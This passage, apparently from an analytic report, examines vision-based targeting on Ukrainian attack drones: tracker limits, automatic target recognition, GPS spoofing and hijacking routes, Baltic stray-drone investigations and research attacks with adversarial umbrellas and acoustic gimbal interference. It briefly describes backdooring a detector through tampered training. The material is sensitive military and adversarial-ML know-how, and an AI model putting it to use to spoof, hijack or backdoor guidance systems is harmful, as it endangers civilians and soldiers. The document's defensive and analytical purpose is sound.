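| 100 m | 19 pixels | 6 seconds |
| 50 m | 38 pixels | 3 seconds |

An operator who locks on from outside a portable jammer's radius of 200 to 300 metres has at most about ten pixels of vehicle to mark. The operator also works from a transmitted copy of the picture, which jamming may already have spoiled too badly for a good lock, however capable the software is. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker PG Robotics, points out in 24 Kanal's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the better electronic warfare protects a target, the better the link must be for the operator even to see it.

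This was a serious obstacle in May 2025, by ISW's dating. A manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that FPV cameras were too poor to recognise targets at 500 metres. Soldiers often struggled to fly a quadcopter close enough to lock on at all, and the guidance coped badly with moving targets. It worked normally on long-range fixed-wing attack drones. The four-pixel estimate makes the complaint about cameras plausible. An operator may know from a reconnaissance drone that a dark smudge beside the road is a truck, but the tracker has only the FPV camera's image to work from.

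Having so few pixels also makes it hard to choose where on a vehicle to strike. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told the two journalists that operators couldn't direct the drone at a particular point, such as a weak spot on a tank. At 500 metres, such a spot is smaller than one pixel. It becomes visible as the drone gets closer, but by then the link may have failed, and a tracker of the kind Xie and colleagues describe steers towards the middle of the box.

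A camera with 1,920 pixels across the same 90-degree view increases the vehicle's length in the image to about 12 pixels at 500 metres, but gives the computer more data to process. Narrowing the original camera's view to 30 degrees increases the length to about 14 pixels, but the operator then sees much less of the surroundings and a gust can more easily push the target out of the picture. Manufacturers told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that they were working mainly on the camera.

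By September 2026, the best systems had locked on to targets from at least 500 metres away on a test range. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports a trial of seven companies' modules on multirotor drones carrying at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

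This is a clear improvement on the 2025 account, especially against moving vehicles, but a test of two or three attempts can't measure reliability precisely. A drone that hits three times in four would pass it 84 per cent of the time, and one that hits only half the time would pass it half the time. The ministry's announcement gives no details of the cameras, the background or any jamming. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko had already found that Ukrainian systems performed excellently on training grounds but unevenly in combat.

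### Following an appearance

Neither of the two tracking formulas contains a term for what the object is. The operator identifies the target as a tank, but the software stores only its appearance, and a haystack or a patch of shadow would also work as a template. If the marker is slightly off and the template includes part of a hedge, the software may end up following the hedge.

The confidence score doesn't reliably show whether the tracker is still following the original target. In one of the trackers that Borne and colleagues use, the network spreads a probability over many possible positions for each side of the box. Their score adds up the probability close to the peak for each side and keeps the lowest of the four sums. If three sides score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.4, perhaps because a tree covers one end of the vehicle, the result is 0.4. A low score is therefore a useful warning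 that the prediction is uncertain. But if the original truck has gone and a similar one stands in plain view, the probability for all four sides may be concentrated near the peak, giving a high score.

Even with nothing else around, the object's appearance changes as the drone approaches and the angle shifts. The software can keep the original template, which gradually stops resembling the target, or replace it with a patch from a newer frame. Replacement causes template drift, in which each new patch is slightly off-centre and the errors add up until the template slides off the object. At 30 frames a second, an error of one twentieth of a pixel per frame, always in the same direction, adds up to 15 pixels after ten seconds, which is most of the length of the example vehicle seen from 100 metres.

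Matthews and colleagues compared these approaches on a 972-frame video of a car. With the original template throughout, the tracker lost the car after frame 312. When the template was replaced in every frame, it had drifted off the car by about frame 200. At 30 frames a second, those failures would come after roughly ten and seven seconds. A drone at 60 kilometres an hour needs 30 seconds to cover 500 metres, so a tracker locked on from that distance could lose the target before the drone reached it. These times are only a rough guide, because the video doesn't show a drone's approach.

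To fix this, the researchers updated the template but kept the first one as a reference. After each match, the software aligns the result with the first template again to remove the accumulated shift. If the two alignments differ too much, it skips the update. This version followed the car to the end. The researchers also started the tracker from deliberately wrong positions, 50 times for each frame, and the corrected version found the car again far more often than the one with a fixed template. On an attack drone, though, the first template may be only four pixels long. Enlarging it to match a vehicle 38 pixels long adds no detail, so it is a weak reference when the drone needs precision.

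Borne and colleagues take a different precaution by allowing an update only when the confidence score is high enough. Otherwise, when a truck passes behind a tree, the software could store a picture of the tree and follow that instead of the truck.

While something hides the target, the system predicts where the target should be. It follows a grid of points across the picture to estimate how the whole view has shifted between frames, and attributes that shift to the camera's movement. It subtracts this shift to find the target's own movement, then assumes the target will continue at the same speed in the same direction. If a truck drives behind a row of trees at 10 metres per second, the system predicts that it will be 20 metres further on after two seconds. If the truck stops behind the trees, the system will still predict that it has kept moving.

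To test this, Borne and colleagues added artificial obstructions to a standard collection of drone videos, and they report that supporting the tracker with the filter consistently improved results. One of their measures is how long a tracker follows an object without outside help before it first fails, because in many real uses nobody can restart it. An attack after link loss is such a case. An operator with a working link who sees the box slide onto a tree can mark the truck again, but once the link is lost, the first serious error may decide where the drone goes.

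Similar objects close together can cause another error. Li and colleagues note that the trackers light enough for most drones rely on similarity of appearance, and that tracking in general assumes an object moves smoothly between frames. Both methods can fail in a convoy. Suppose the chosen truck scores 0.8 for similarity and the one behind it scores 0.6. Dust then covers part of the first truck and its score falls to 0.5, so the second truck now has the highest score. If the software updates its template at this point, it stores the second truck's appearance, and the tracker may not return to the first truck when the dust clears.

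Sudden camera movement makes such a switch more likely. In the example camera, a one-degree turn shifts the centre of the picture by nearly six pixels, more than the vehicle's length in the picture at 500 metres. After a jolt, the second truck can appear exactly where the first had just been. Software can reduce this risk by correcting for the camera's movement, provided it measures that movement correctly. Researchers have also deliberately caused such errors with printed patterns and with sound.

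### Recognising a target without a human marker

Automatic target recognition begins with a detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people drew boxes around objects and labelled them. The detector needs no template, and for each frame it produces boxes, each with a class, such as truck or artillery piece, and a score. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on existing open-source vision models, which saves them time and money.

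A detector's classes are fixed in training. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) describes a system from ZIR that recognises seven types of target. A detector with no class for combine harvesters can only ignore one or give it the closest label it has, which may be "truck". The "truck" class also covers both army lorries and bakers' vans unless the training pictures separate them. The labels don't establish whether a vehicle is a lawful target, which depends on who is using it and for what.

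The software acts only on boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also more false ones. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 other objects that look a little like trucks, such as farm machines, sheds and wrecks. The figures below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

| Threshold | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False alarms | Share of marked objects that are military trucks |
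|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 10 | 44% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |

At the medium threshold, the detector wrongly marks only one in every hundred of the other objects, but more than half of its marks are wrong because the other objects far outnumber the trucks. The same detector would do much better on a road that carries only military traffic, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of what else was in view.

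Errors also accumulate over time because the detector checks every frame. If it wrongly marks something in one frame out of every thousand and handles ten frames a second, five minutes of searching will produce about three false alarms. Designers can require the same mark in several successive frames, which removes brief glitches. This helps much less with a tractor that resembles a truck, since it will probably still look like a truck in the next frame. Developers cited in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* caution that their software behaves differently as the weather and visibility change, so a threshold that suits a clear day may work poorly in mist.

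The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with the box it draws around a detected object. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* describes a test in which the Ukrainian volunteer group Wild Hornets showed a drone outlining people in green. The crosshairs then moved onto one of them, tracking began and that outline turned red. If an operator chooses which outline to track, a false alarm is an extra outline on the screen, so a low detection threshold is tolerable. The operator can also mark something the detector missed.

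Removing the operator from this step takes very little new technology. The tracker in Xie and colleagues' formula needs a template, and the calculation is the same whether a person or a detector supplies it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its online defence marketplace already offers target recognition and automatic terminal guidance as separate items among 46 AI products. Software can join the two by passing the detector's bounding box directly to the tracker.

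| Arrangement | Who picks the individual object | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock alone | The operator, from the video | None, since there is no detector |
| Detector with operator's choice | The operator, usually from boxes the software has drawn | An extra box on the screen |
| Detector with automatic lock | The software, within an area and classes that people have set | Possibly an attack on the wrong object |

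The Ukrainian defence ministry describes the last arrangement in its account of "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated grid square, where the onboard system takes over. The software looks for military equipment, places the tracking marker itself and guides the dive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that, against an air defence position, the system "identifies the launcher or radar, automatically designates the target" and steers for a precise dive. The ministry's account gives no rates for missed targets or false alarms.

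The ministry also says a human still makes the decision to strike. This is consistent with its account only if that decision means choosing the square and the kind of equipment, because the person may never have seen the launcher that the drone eventually hits.

In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports that a Swedish drone also chose its own target and bombed it, using a map that people had drawn. Such a map can keep the drone away from a village, but choosing among several vehicles inside the boundary takes another rule. If that rule is to pick the highest score, the drone attacks whatever most resembles its training pictures, which may not be the most important target or the one with the fewest civilians nearby.

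In the September 2026 trial, the drone had to acquire the moving vehicle "independently", according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). That could mean that the detector chose the vehicle, or that the pilot pointed the drone at the vehicle and the software drew a box around it.

The software can also replace the operator's choice of target with its own during an attack. Suppose an operator locks onto a truck, the link fails, and the truck disappears behind some trees. A tracker alone would have to rely on its prediction of the truck's movement. A drone that also has a detector can search for a truck and lock on again, so the attack is more likely to continue. But the detector searches for any truck, and the first one to come out from behind the trees may not be the one the operator chose.

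## Threat analysis: which routes to hijacking onboard autonomy closes

Tracking software can follow the wrong truck by accident, but an attacker who wants to send a drone to a particular place must control an input that affects where it flies. Jamming blocks two of these inputs, the command link and satellite navigation, but there are several others. Adding a camera doesn't automatically close any of these routes to hijacking. A route closes only if the drone ignores the input or checks it against something the attacker can't alter.

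| Input | What an attacker who controls it gains | What onboard vision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | The operator's powers: steering, choosing a target, activating the lock | Reduces the risk, since the drone needs orders for less of the flight; removes it only if the drone ignores orders |
| Satellite navigation | A false position, and so a wrong course | Removes the risk if the drone ignores satellites; reduces it if the drone checks them against the camera |
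| Ground station | The crew's own powers, with valid passwords, over drones in flight and on the ground | Leaves the risk, unless the drone accepts no orders after launch |
| Mission file | The route, the target and the area in which software may attack | Leaves the risk |
| Stored maps and images | A false position each time the camera matches the ground | Creates the risk |
| Software updates | Any behaviour the hardware allows, possibly across a whole fleet | Leaves the risk and adds more software to alter |
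| Supplied components | Anything from one false sensor reading to full control | Leaves the risk and adds a camera, a computer and a neural network |
| Camera view | A false position, or a lock on the wrong object | Creates the risk |

### Orders, files and parts

To forge orders over the command link, an attacker has to make the drone accept them as the operator's. The usual defence is authentication. The ground station adds to every order a short code computed from the order and a secret key, and the drone discards any order with the wrong code. Authentication works just as well on a drone with no camera. It doesn't help against jamming, which stops the real orders from arriving, so a drone may need both authentication and onboard vision. A target lock can make a poorly protected link more useful to a hijacker, who only has to mark an object instead of flying the drone all the way into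 it.

Intercepting a drone's video is much easier than controlling its flight. By 2009 militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to download live, unencrypted video from American Predator drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. They could not steer the drones.

An attacker inside the ground station doesn't need to forge commands, because orders sent from there already carry the right codes. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed that Iran had penetrated an American command centre and taken control of seven or eight drones over Syria and Iraq. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) reports that the Iranian news agency Fars published footage, supposedly from a drone, that included a crash landing. Intercepting a drone's video feed could yield the same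 footage, so it doesn't prove that Iran steered any drone.

Onboard vision gives no protection against a forged mission file, and a drone that navigates well is more likely to reach the false destination. Visual navigation also makes the stored map a target. If someone shifts the coordinates of a satellite image two kilometres to the east, the camera's view still matches it with a high score because the picture is unchanged. But every position fix is then two kilometres too far east, so the autopilot steers the drone two kilometres too far west. An accidental error in preparing the map would have the same effect. A digital signature on the file reveals tampering after signing but not an error made before it. Comparing a few visual fixes with satellite-navigation positions before the drone reaches the jammed area could reveal both.

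A malicious software update could change almost anything the drone does, and it may go to thousands of drones. Signatures help here too, unless the attacker has stolen the signing key or altered the software before the manufacturer signed it. Machine vision also relies on neural networks, which are hard to inspect. Tampering with one of the open-source models that Ukrainian engineers use would carry over into their products. An attacker who interfered with a model's training could make a detector that works normally except when a particular pattern appears. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this unless the test pictures included the pattern.

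The damage a compromised component can do depends on its job. A camera check can catch a satellite receiver that reports false positions, but a compromised flight computer can ignore the camera. Someone who tampers with a part in a factory is unlikely to know where the drone will fly months later, so to steer it to a chosen place they need a way to send instructions during the flight or a trigger set in advance, such as a date, a location or an image. If the drone has no radio receiver, they have only preset triggers, which are better suited to sabotage than to hijacking.

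An enemy can also capture a drone and reuse it without hijacking it in flight. Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia may be stockpiling captured Ukrainian drones for an attack that would look Ukrainian, according to UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, a summary of a report in The Times. The PIN code on the VGI-9 module makes such reuse harder.

### Target lock for the last seconds

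At 60 kilometres an hour, a ten-kilometre flight takes ten minutes, and a lock made 500 metres from the target covers the last 30 seconds. Before that, the drone is as exposed to forged orders as one without the module. A simple FPV drone like Jajcay's has no satellite receiver to spoof, so the command link is the main way to steer it from outside. The lock may not close that route completely. The operator of a VGI-9 can still adjust the point of impact if the link survives, so the module evidently still accepts some orders.

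A target lock protects a long-range drone even less. If the drone locks on from one kilometre away at the end of a 1,000-kilometre flight, the lock covers a thousandth of the route. Spoofing earlier in the flight may already have sent the drone to the wrong country, with its target refinery out of view.

Adding automatic target recognition can make spoofing more harmful. Ukraine's "middle strike" drones begin their own search for targets in a designated grid square. If such a drone relies on satellite navigation to tell when it has reached the square, spoofing that shifts its apparent position by one kilometre moves the search area by the same distance. The search area may then include a village that the original boundary was drawn to exclude. The drone could attack something in a place that nobody approved, even if its detector works as designed.

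### Vision blended with satellite navigation

A navigation computer with two position readings usually combines them by inverse-variance weighting. Each reading gets a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error. For a satellite reading *s* with error *σ*ₛ and a visual reading *v* with error *σ*ᵥ, the combined estimate is

(*s*/*σ*ₛ² + *v*/*σ*ᵥ²) / (1/*σ*ₛ² + 1/*σ*ᵥ²)

Suppose the typical errors are 3 metres for satellite navigation and 15 metres for vision. The weights are 1/9 and 1/225, a ratio of 25 to 1, so the satellite reading gets 25/26 of the weight (about 96 per cent). This is a sensible way to combine the readings when neither has been falsified and their errors are independent. It reduces the typical error from 3 metres with satellite navigation alone to about 2.9.

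If a false signal shifts the satellite reading by 1,000 metres, the estimate moves by about 960 metres, so the camera removes only four per cent of the error. The computer still reports an expected error of 2.9 metres, because it calculates that figure from the sensors' assumed accuracy, not from how closely their readings agree.

A consistency check prevents this by comparing the satellite and vision readings before combining them. With typical errors of 3 metres for satellite and 15 metres for vision, the readings should typically differ by about √(3² + 15²), or 15.3 metres. If the computer rejects any difference more than three times as large, the limit is 46 metres, and it rejects a jump of 1,000 metres at once. The drone can then continue on vision alone, with an error of 15 metres. An attacker could still shift the satellite reading by 40 metres without failing the check, which would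 move the combined estimate by 38 metres. That could make the drone miss a storage tank, but it wouldn't be enough to divert the drone to another country.

The check becomes much weaker when the camera performs badly. If snow or forest increases the visual error to 150 metres, the same rule allows a difference of 450 metres, and the satellite reading gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Over open water, there may be no visual fix to compare. The check also can't determine which reading is wrong, so the drone would follow a bad map if it always used the camera reading, or a spoofed signal if it always used the satellite one. A third source, such as inertial navigation, can settle the disagreement while its own drift remains small.

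Visual odometry protects less well than matching against stored images because it measures movement, not absolute position. The computer predicts the next position by adding the measured movement to its last estimate, then compares the satellite reading with that prediction. If the false readings move away from the true position in small steps, each one can pass the check and pull the next prediction further off. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a 2003 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory that describes this gradual deception. Comparing movement over a longer distance helps, because odometry with a one per cent error should be within about 100 metres after ten kilometres, so a false displacement of a kilometre would stand out.

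The two readings also have to be independent. Matching software such as Sharma's searches only the part of the satellite image around the drone's estimated position. If that estimate blends in satellite navigation readings and spoofing has already shifted it, the software searches the wrong area and may find no match, leaving nothing to contradict the false reading. A safer design keeps a separate position estimate that doesn't use satellite navigation.

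In June 2012 a University of Texas team showed how false GPS data can mislead a drone that combines GPS with other sensors. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the team tested its own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmodified Hornet Mini, about 1.5 metres long and representative of those that police used. It had GPS, an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors, but no visual check on its position. While it hovered at about 18 metres, a transmitter 620 metres away sent false GPS signals indicating that it was moving. The autopilot responded by moving the drone in the opposite direction.

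The team also forced the drone downwards, even though its computer took height readings only from the altimeter, not from GPS. The computer still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, so false vertical speeds changed its height estimate.

Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) quotes a university press release that calls the school's test the first known unequivocal demonstration of taking over a drone by GPS spoofing. The test showed short-term control in three dimensions. Conditions were favourable, since the team knew where the drone was and a safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash this way is not difficult but steering it finely is. The attacker has to track the drone's true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will respond.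 That is much harder with an enemy drone on an unknown route than with one's own drone hovering over a test range.

Checks on the satellite signal itself can catch some spoofing before it affects the blended estimate. Shepard and colleagues describe several, none of them foolproof. A receiver can measure signal power, but this usually misses a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. It can look for distortion where the real and false signals overlap, although reflections from the surroundings cause similar distortion. A receiver with several antennas can compare the directions signals arrive from, since real signals come from satellites spread across the sky and a lone spoofer sends all its signals from one place. Cryptographic signatures can prove that a satellite produced a signal, but an attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it after a delay.

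Ukraine's newer long-range drones combine antennas that filter out spoofing signals with cameras and inertial navigation for when satellite navigation fails, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026).

A drone that rejects a false satellite signal still loses satellite navigation, just as it would under jamming. Ukraine's Lima system sends false coordinates to Russian drones and missiles. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru*, based on a Politico article, credits it with jamming more than 20,500 Shahed attack drones in 18 months. Even a crude check should reject a position in Peru, some 12,000 kilometres away, but the weapon could still miss because it would have to rely on its remaining sensors.

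This misdirection falls well short of hijacking. Skoretsky, interviewed in Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*, acknowledges that jammed weapons still fall and hit something. Euronews (2024) reports that Ukraine listed 22 per cent of the drones in an October 2024 Russian attack as "lost", and 45 per cent in an attack two months later. If the counts are right, many drones failed to reach their targets, but that doesn't mean anyone chose where they came down.

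### No outside signal after launch

If a drone accepts no radio signals after launch, an attacker cannot forge its orders or spoof its satellite receiver. The drone navigates with a camera, stored maps and motion sensors. An attacker can still try to deceive the camera or tamper with the drone before launch. The mission file and the map also become more critical, because operators cannot correct them after launch.

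It also means the crew cannot send the drone a corrected position or call it back if its own navigation fails. Over water or solid cloud, the drone may stray even without enemy interference. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error on an independent flight of 200 kilometres could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

Some manufacturers therefore don't close off every signal. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that the company's inertially guided weapons make their final correction by comparing the camera's view with a map. The company also wants a human to make the final decision. If that decision comes during the flight, the weapon needs a command link protected against forged orders. Such a weapon can still ignore satellite navigation completely, so keeping a human involved need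 not expose it to spoofed satellite signals.

### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA had lost. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed its command link, which forced it onto autopilot. The engineer said they then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran when its computer calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan.

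The engineer also attributed the damage to the drone's underside, which Iran had covered with banners, to a rough landing. By this account, the landing site near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, was at almost the same altitude as the base, but a difference of a few metres made the landing rough. The visible damage fits this explanation, but it would also fit a rough landing after a malfunction.

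US officials blamed a malfunction, but couldn't explain how Iran had obtained the drone intact. *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (Goldsmith, 2011) also doubted the Iranian account and cited an unnamed American official who called it "ludicrous". The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reported that American cyberwarfare specialists were deeply sceptical, but noted that none of the technical hurdles was impossible to overcome.

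The main technical objection to Iran's claims is that the drone should have used encrypted military GPS, which is extremely difficult to spoof. Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable" for this reason. They add that if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signal to jamming, an attacker could have jammed that signal and spoofed the civilian one. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 worked this way, so although Iran certainly has the drone, its account of the capture remains unproven.

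The proposed fallback to civilian satellite signals would be a weakness in newer designs too. A drone may navigate safely by camera over land, then return to those signals as soon as it finds nothing to match. An attacker who knows this can wait until the drone reaches water or create conditions in which the camera fails. The drone therefore has to treat the satellite signal as possibly false, even when it has no better source of position.

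### Drones that strayed around the Baltic

The largest set of suspected steering cases involves long-range Ukrainian drones. They were still straying in November 2026, when at least four entered Baltic airspace in one night during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, Reuters).

There is good evidence of Russian interference in the region. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced some of it to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, both near known Russian electronic-warfare units, according to Defense News. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, counted 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad in May 2026, up from three in early 2025. He put their reach at 450 kilometres without explaining how he measured it, according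 to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*. Russia has often denied such accusations.

These transmitters can't explain every stray drone. The Russian port of Ust-Luga, a frequent Ukrainian target, is more than 600 kilometres from Kaliningrad. If Kuliešius's figure is right, interference around the port must come from elsewhere, though a drone could have received false signals from Kaliningrad earlier in its flight.

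BB.lv's *Эксперты объяснили, как Россия перенаправляет украинские дроны в сторону стран Балтии* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph article, explains how Russia could deliberately steer Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states. Jamming first makes the drone lose the real satellite signals. A stronger false signal then makes it calculate a position deeper inside Russia than its real one, so it turns west to get back on course. Ramsey Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, adds that a false date could make the drone's computer malfunction or restart. That might bring the drone down but wouldn't steer it. The westward turn is technically plausible, but the experts don't show that Russia used this method on any particular drone.

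Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, made a stronger claim, that Ukrainian investigations had proved Russia was deliberately diverting drones, Defense News reports. The remarks it quotes from him include no flight data. Lithuania also accused Russia of steering drones into NATO airspace, and Russia denied it. Jonatan Vseviov, the top civil servant at Estonia's foreign ministry, attributed the incursions only to "Russian jamming" in The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

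Three completed investigations found no evidence that anyone had deliberately steered drones into the country concerned. Finnish police and border guards examined four armed Ukrainian drones that came down in March and April 2026. They concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed the drones off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Once a drone can no longer determine its position, a crosswind of 10 metres per second will push it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour if it holds a constant heading.

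A drone that crashed in Tartu County, Estonia, in August 2025 was Ukrainian and had probably flown in a straight line from Russia through Latvia, according to ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County*. Estonian investigators found no sign that anyone had deliberately directed it into Estonia, but they couldn't establish its full route without help from Russia.

Prosecutors closed the case of the drone that hit Estonia's Auvere power station in March 2026 without establishing the drone's origin, because the impact and explosion had destroyed too much of it, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service had initially confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian, Military Times reported. The service found no indication of a deliberate act against Estonia.

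These findings don't rule out spoofing. A recovered flight log would help distinguish it from jamming if the log recorded the drone's computed positions and investigators could compare them with radar tracks. Gaps in the satellite fixes would suggest jamming, while fixes that the receiver reported as valid but that were in the wrong place would suggest spoofing. Neither would establish why the transmitter was operating. It would be much stronger evidence of hijacking if carefully matched false positions had led a series of drones to the same destination.

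According to UNIAN, Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official at Latvia's defence ministry, argues that Russia may have found a cheap way to create disorder by diverting individual drones. A drone incident in May deepened a dispute in Latvia's governing coalition, and the prime minister soon announced her resignation. A drone only has to cross a long border to cause this kind of trouble, so even crude spoofing could be enough.

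Whatever Russia intended, onboard vision could prevent many of these incidents over land, including those caused partly by wind. It would help much less over open water in the Gulf of Finland, where a drone bound for Ust-Luga or Primorsk may make its final approach.

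## Laboratory and field experiments in deceiving drone vision

A drone that navigates and attacks by camera can ignore false radio signals, but anyone who changes what the camera records can affect where it flies. Most public evidence comes from researchers' experiments with civilian drones and ordinary vehicles. The attacks ranged from succeeding in every trial to having no effect, and mostly did worse as the tests became more realistic.

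Many of the experiments use an adversarial pattern, an image that a computer has designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers paste a trial pattern into many pictures, calculate how small changes to it would alter the network's output, adjust it and repeat. Leaving out the terms that keep the pattern printable, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, write the goal roughly as

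best *δ* = arg min over *δ* of E[*L*(*x*′(*δ*, *θ*))]

Here *δ* is the pattern, *θ* stands for the viewing conditions, and *x*′ is the picture with the pattern in it. *L* measures how strongly the network still responds to the vehicle, and E is the average over all the pictures and conditions.

A pattern is much harder to design when it must work across different vehicles and views. Shrestha and colleagues' attack succeeded on all 24 pictures when they designed a separate printable pattern for each, but on only 10 when they used a single pattern for every vehicle and view. The lower figure is the relevant one because a truck can't be repainted for each camera angle.

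### An umbrella that draws a following drone closer

In the FlyTrap experiments, Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas that make a following drone's tracker shrink its bounding box to a small part of the umbrella. The control software treats a smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer to restore the box's size.

An object's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. If the tracker locks onto a patch half as tall as the person, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6 metres, where the patch looks as tall as the person did from 12 metres. Some of the patterns contain ever smaller details, so the tracker's box keeps shrinking as the camera approaches and the drone doesn't stop.

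The researchers tested this on four trackers whose networks they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box was back to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every test ended with the drone within 9 metres of the umbrella, the range of a net gun, although some had started inside that distance. The patterns with ever smaller details, made for two of the trackers, brought the drone within half a metre every time, which counted as a crash, while the simpler patterns never did.

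Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose software they didn't know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres on six flights and within 6 metres on three, but never within half a metre. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 normally follow from about 2 metres. The Neo crashed on six flights and the X1 on eight. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones, so the pattern mattered. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, and its pattern resembles a standing person.

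The patterns transferred poorly between trackers. In tests on recorded video, the researchers averaged the success rate over a range of thresholds for how far the box had to shrink and how confident the tracker had to be. The patterns with ever smaller details, which could pull a drone all the way in, scored 54 per cent against the tracker they were made for but only 4 per cent against others. The simpler patterns fell from 34 to 13 per cent, which made them more useful against an unknown model.

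The umbrella worked well up to about 20 metres and had some effect at 30 or 40. It still worked when aimed about 10 degrees off, but did much worse at 30 degrees.

Drawing a drone closer does not protect against an attack drone, which is designed to hit its target rather than keep its distance, so a smaller box would not make it turn away. At most, the umbrella might move the point of impact from the person to part of the umbrella. The method makes more sense against a reconnaissance drone that follows from a fixed distance, because soldiers could net it or shoot it down once it came close. Printed patterns can still control the tracker's box on an attack drone, sometimes even on a product whose software the attacker has never examined.

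### Sound that turns the camera

Many camera drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. A gyroscope in the mount measures rotation, and the motors turn the camera the other way to cancel it. Sound at the right pitch makes a tiny moving part inside the gyroscope vibrate, which produces a false rotation reading and causes the motors to turn the camera when they shouldn't.

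In the Banshee experiments, Li and colleagues used sound to move a drone's camera and make its tracker switch targets. Back-and-forth movements would cancel out, so their software adjusts the sound during the attack to make the movements add up in one direction, until a second object that the attackers have placed nearby appears where the tracker expects the original target.

The simulations covered five trackers and the measured behaviour of two commercial gimbals, with 108 trials in each case, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles. On average, the tracker switched to the second object in 75.0 per cent of trials and lost both objects in another 18.6 per cent, so the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6 per cent. Without the sound, four of the five trackers never failed in calm conditions. The fifth failed in 24 per cent of calm trials and 75 per cent of trials in gusty wind, so its high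 failure rate under attack is partly due to its own unreliability.

Tracking failed in 95.5 per cent of the 110 physical trials, counting both switched and lost targets. The tracker switched targets in 79.1 per cent of trials. In 100 of the trials, the drone was on a bench. In the other ten, a commercial drone hovered at about five metres while its built-in software tracked one of two pedestrians roughly three metres apart. The software switched to the other pedestrian six times, lost the target twice and kept following the right person twice.

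The attack depends on demanding assumptions. In the main version, the attacker first studies an identical gimbal, then gets physical access to the drone, perhaps by posing as a maintenance technician, and attaches a sound source and a motion sensor. During the flight, the attacker must track the drone and both objects in three dimensions in real time. The second object must be close to the target in a suitable direction, with nothing else nearby. An enemy who could attach equipment to a drone before launch could stop it more simply, for example with a small explosive charge.

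Li and colleagues also tested a contactless version, but only with the speaker about ten centimetres below the gimbal. They cite earlier acoustic attacks at up to 7.6 metres and suggest that special emitters or lasers might reach beyond 100 metres, but they didn't test target switching at either distance. The conference's reviewers warned that the flight results apply only to the conditions tested, and questioned whether other gimbals would respond the same way.

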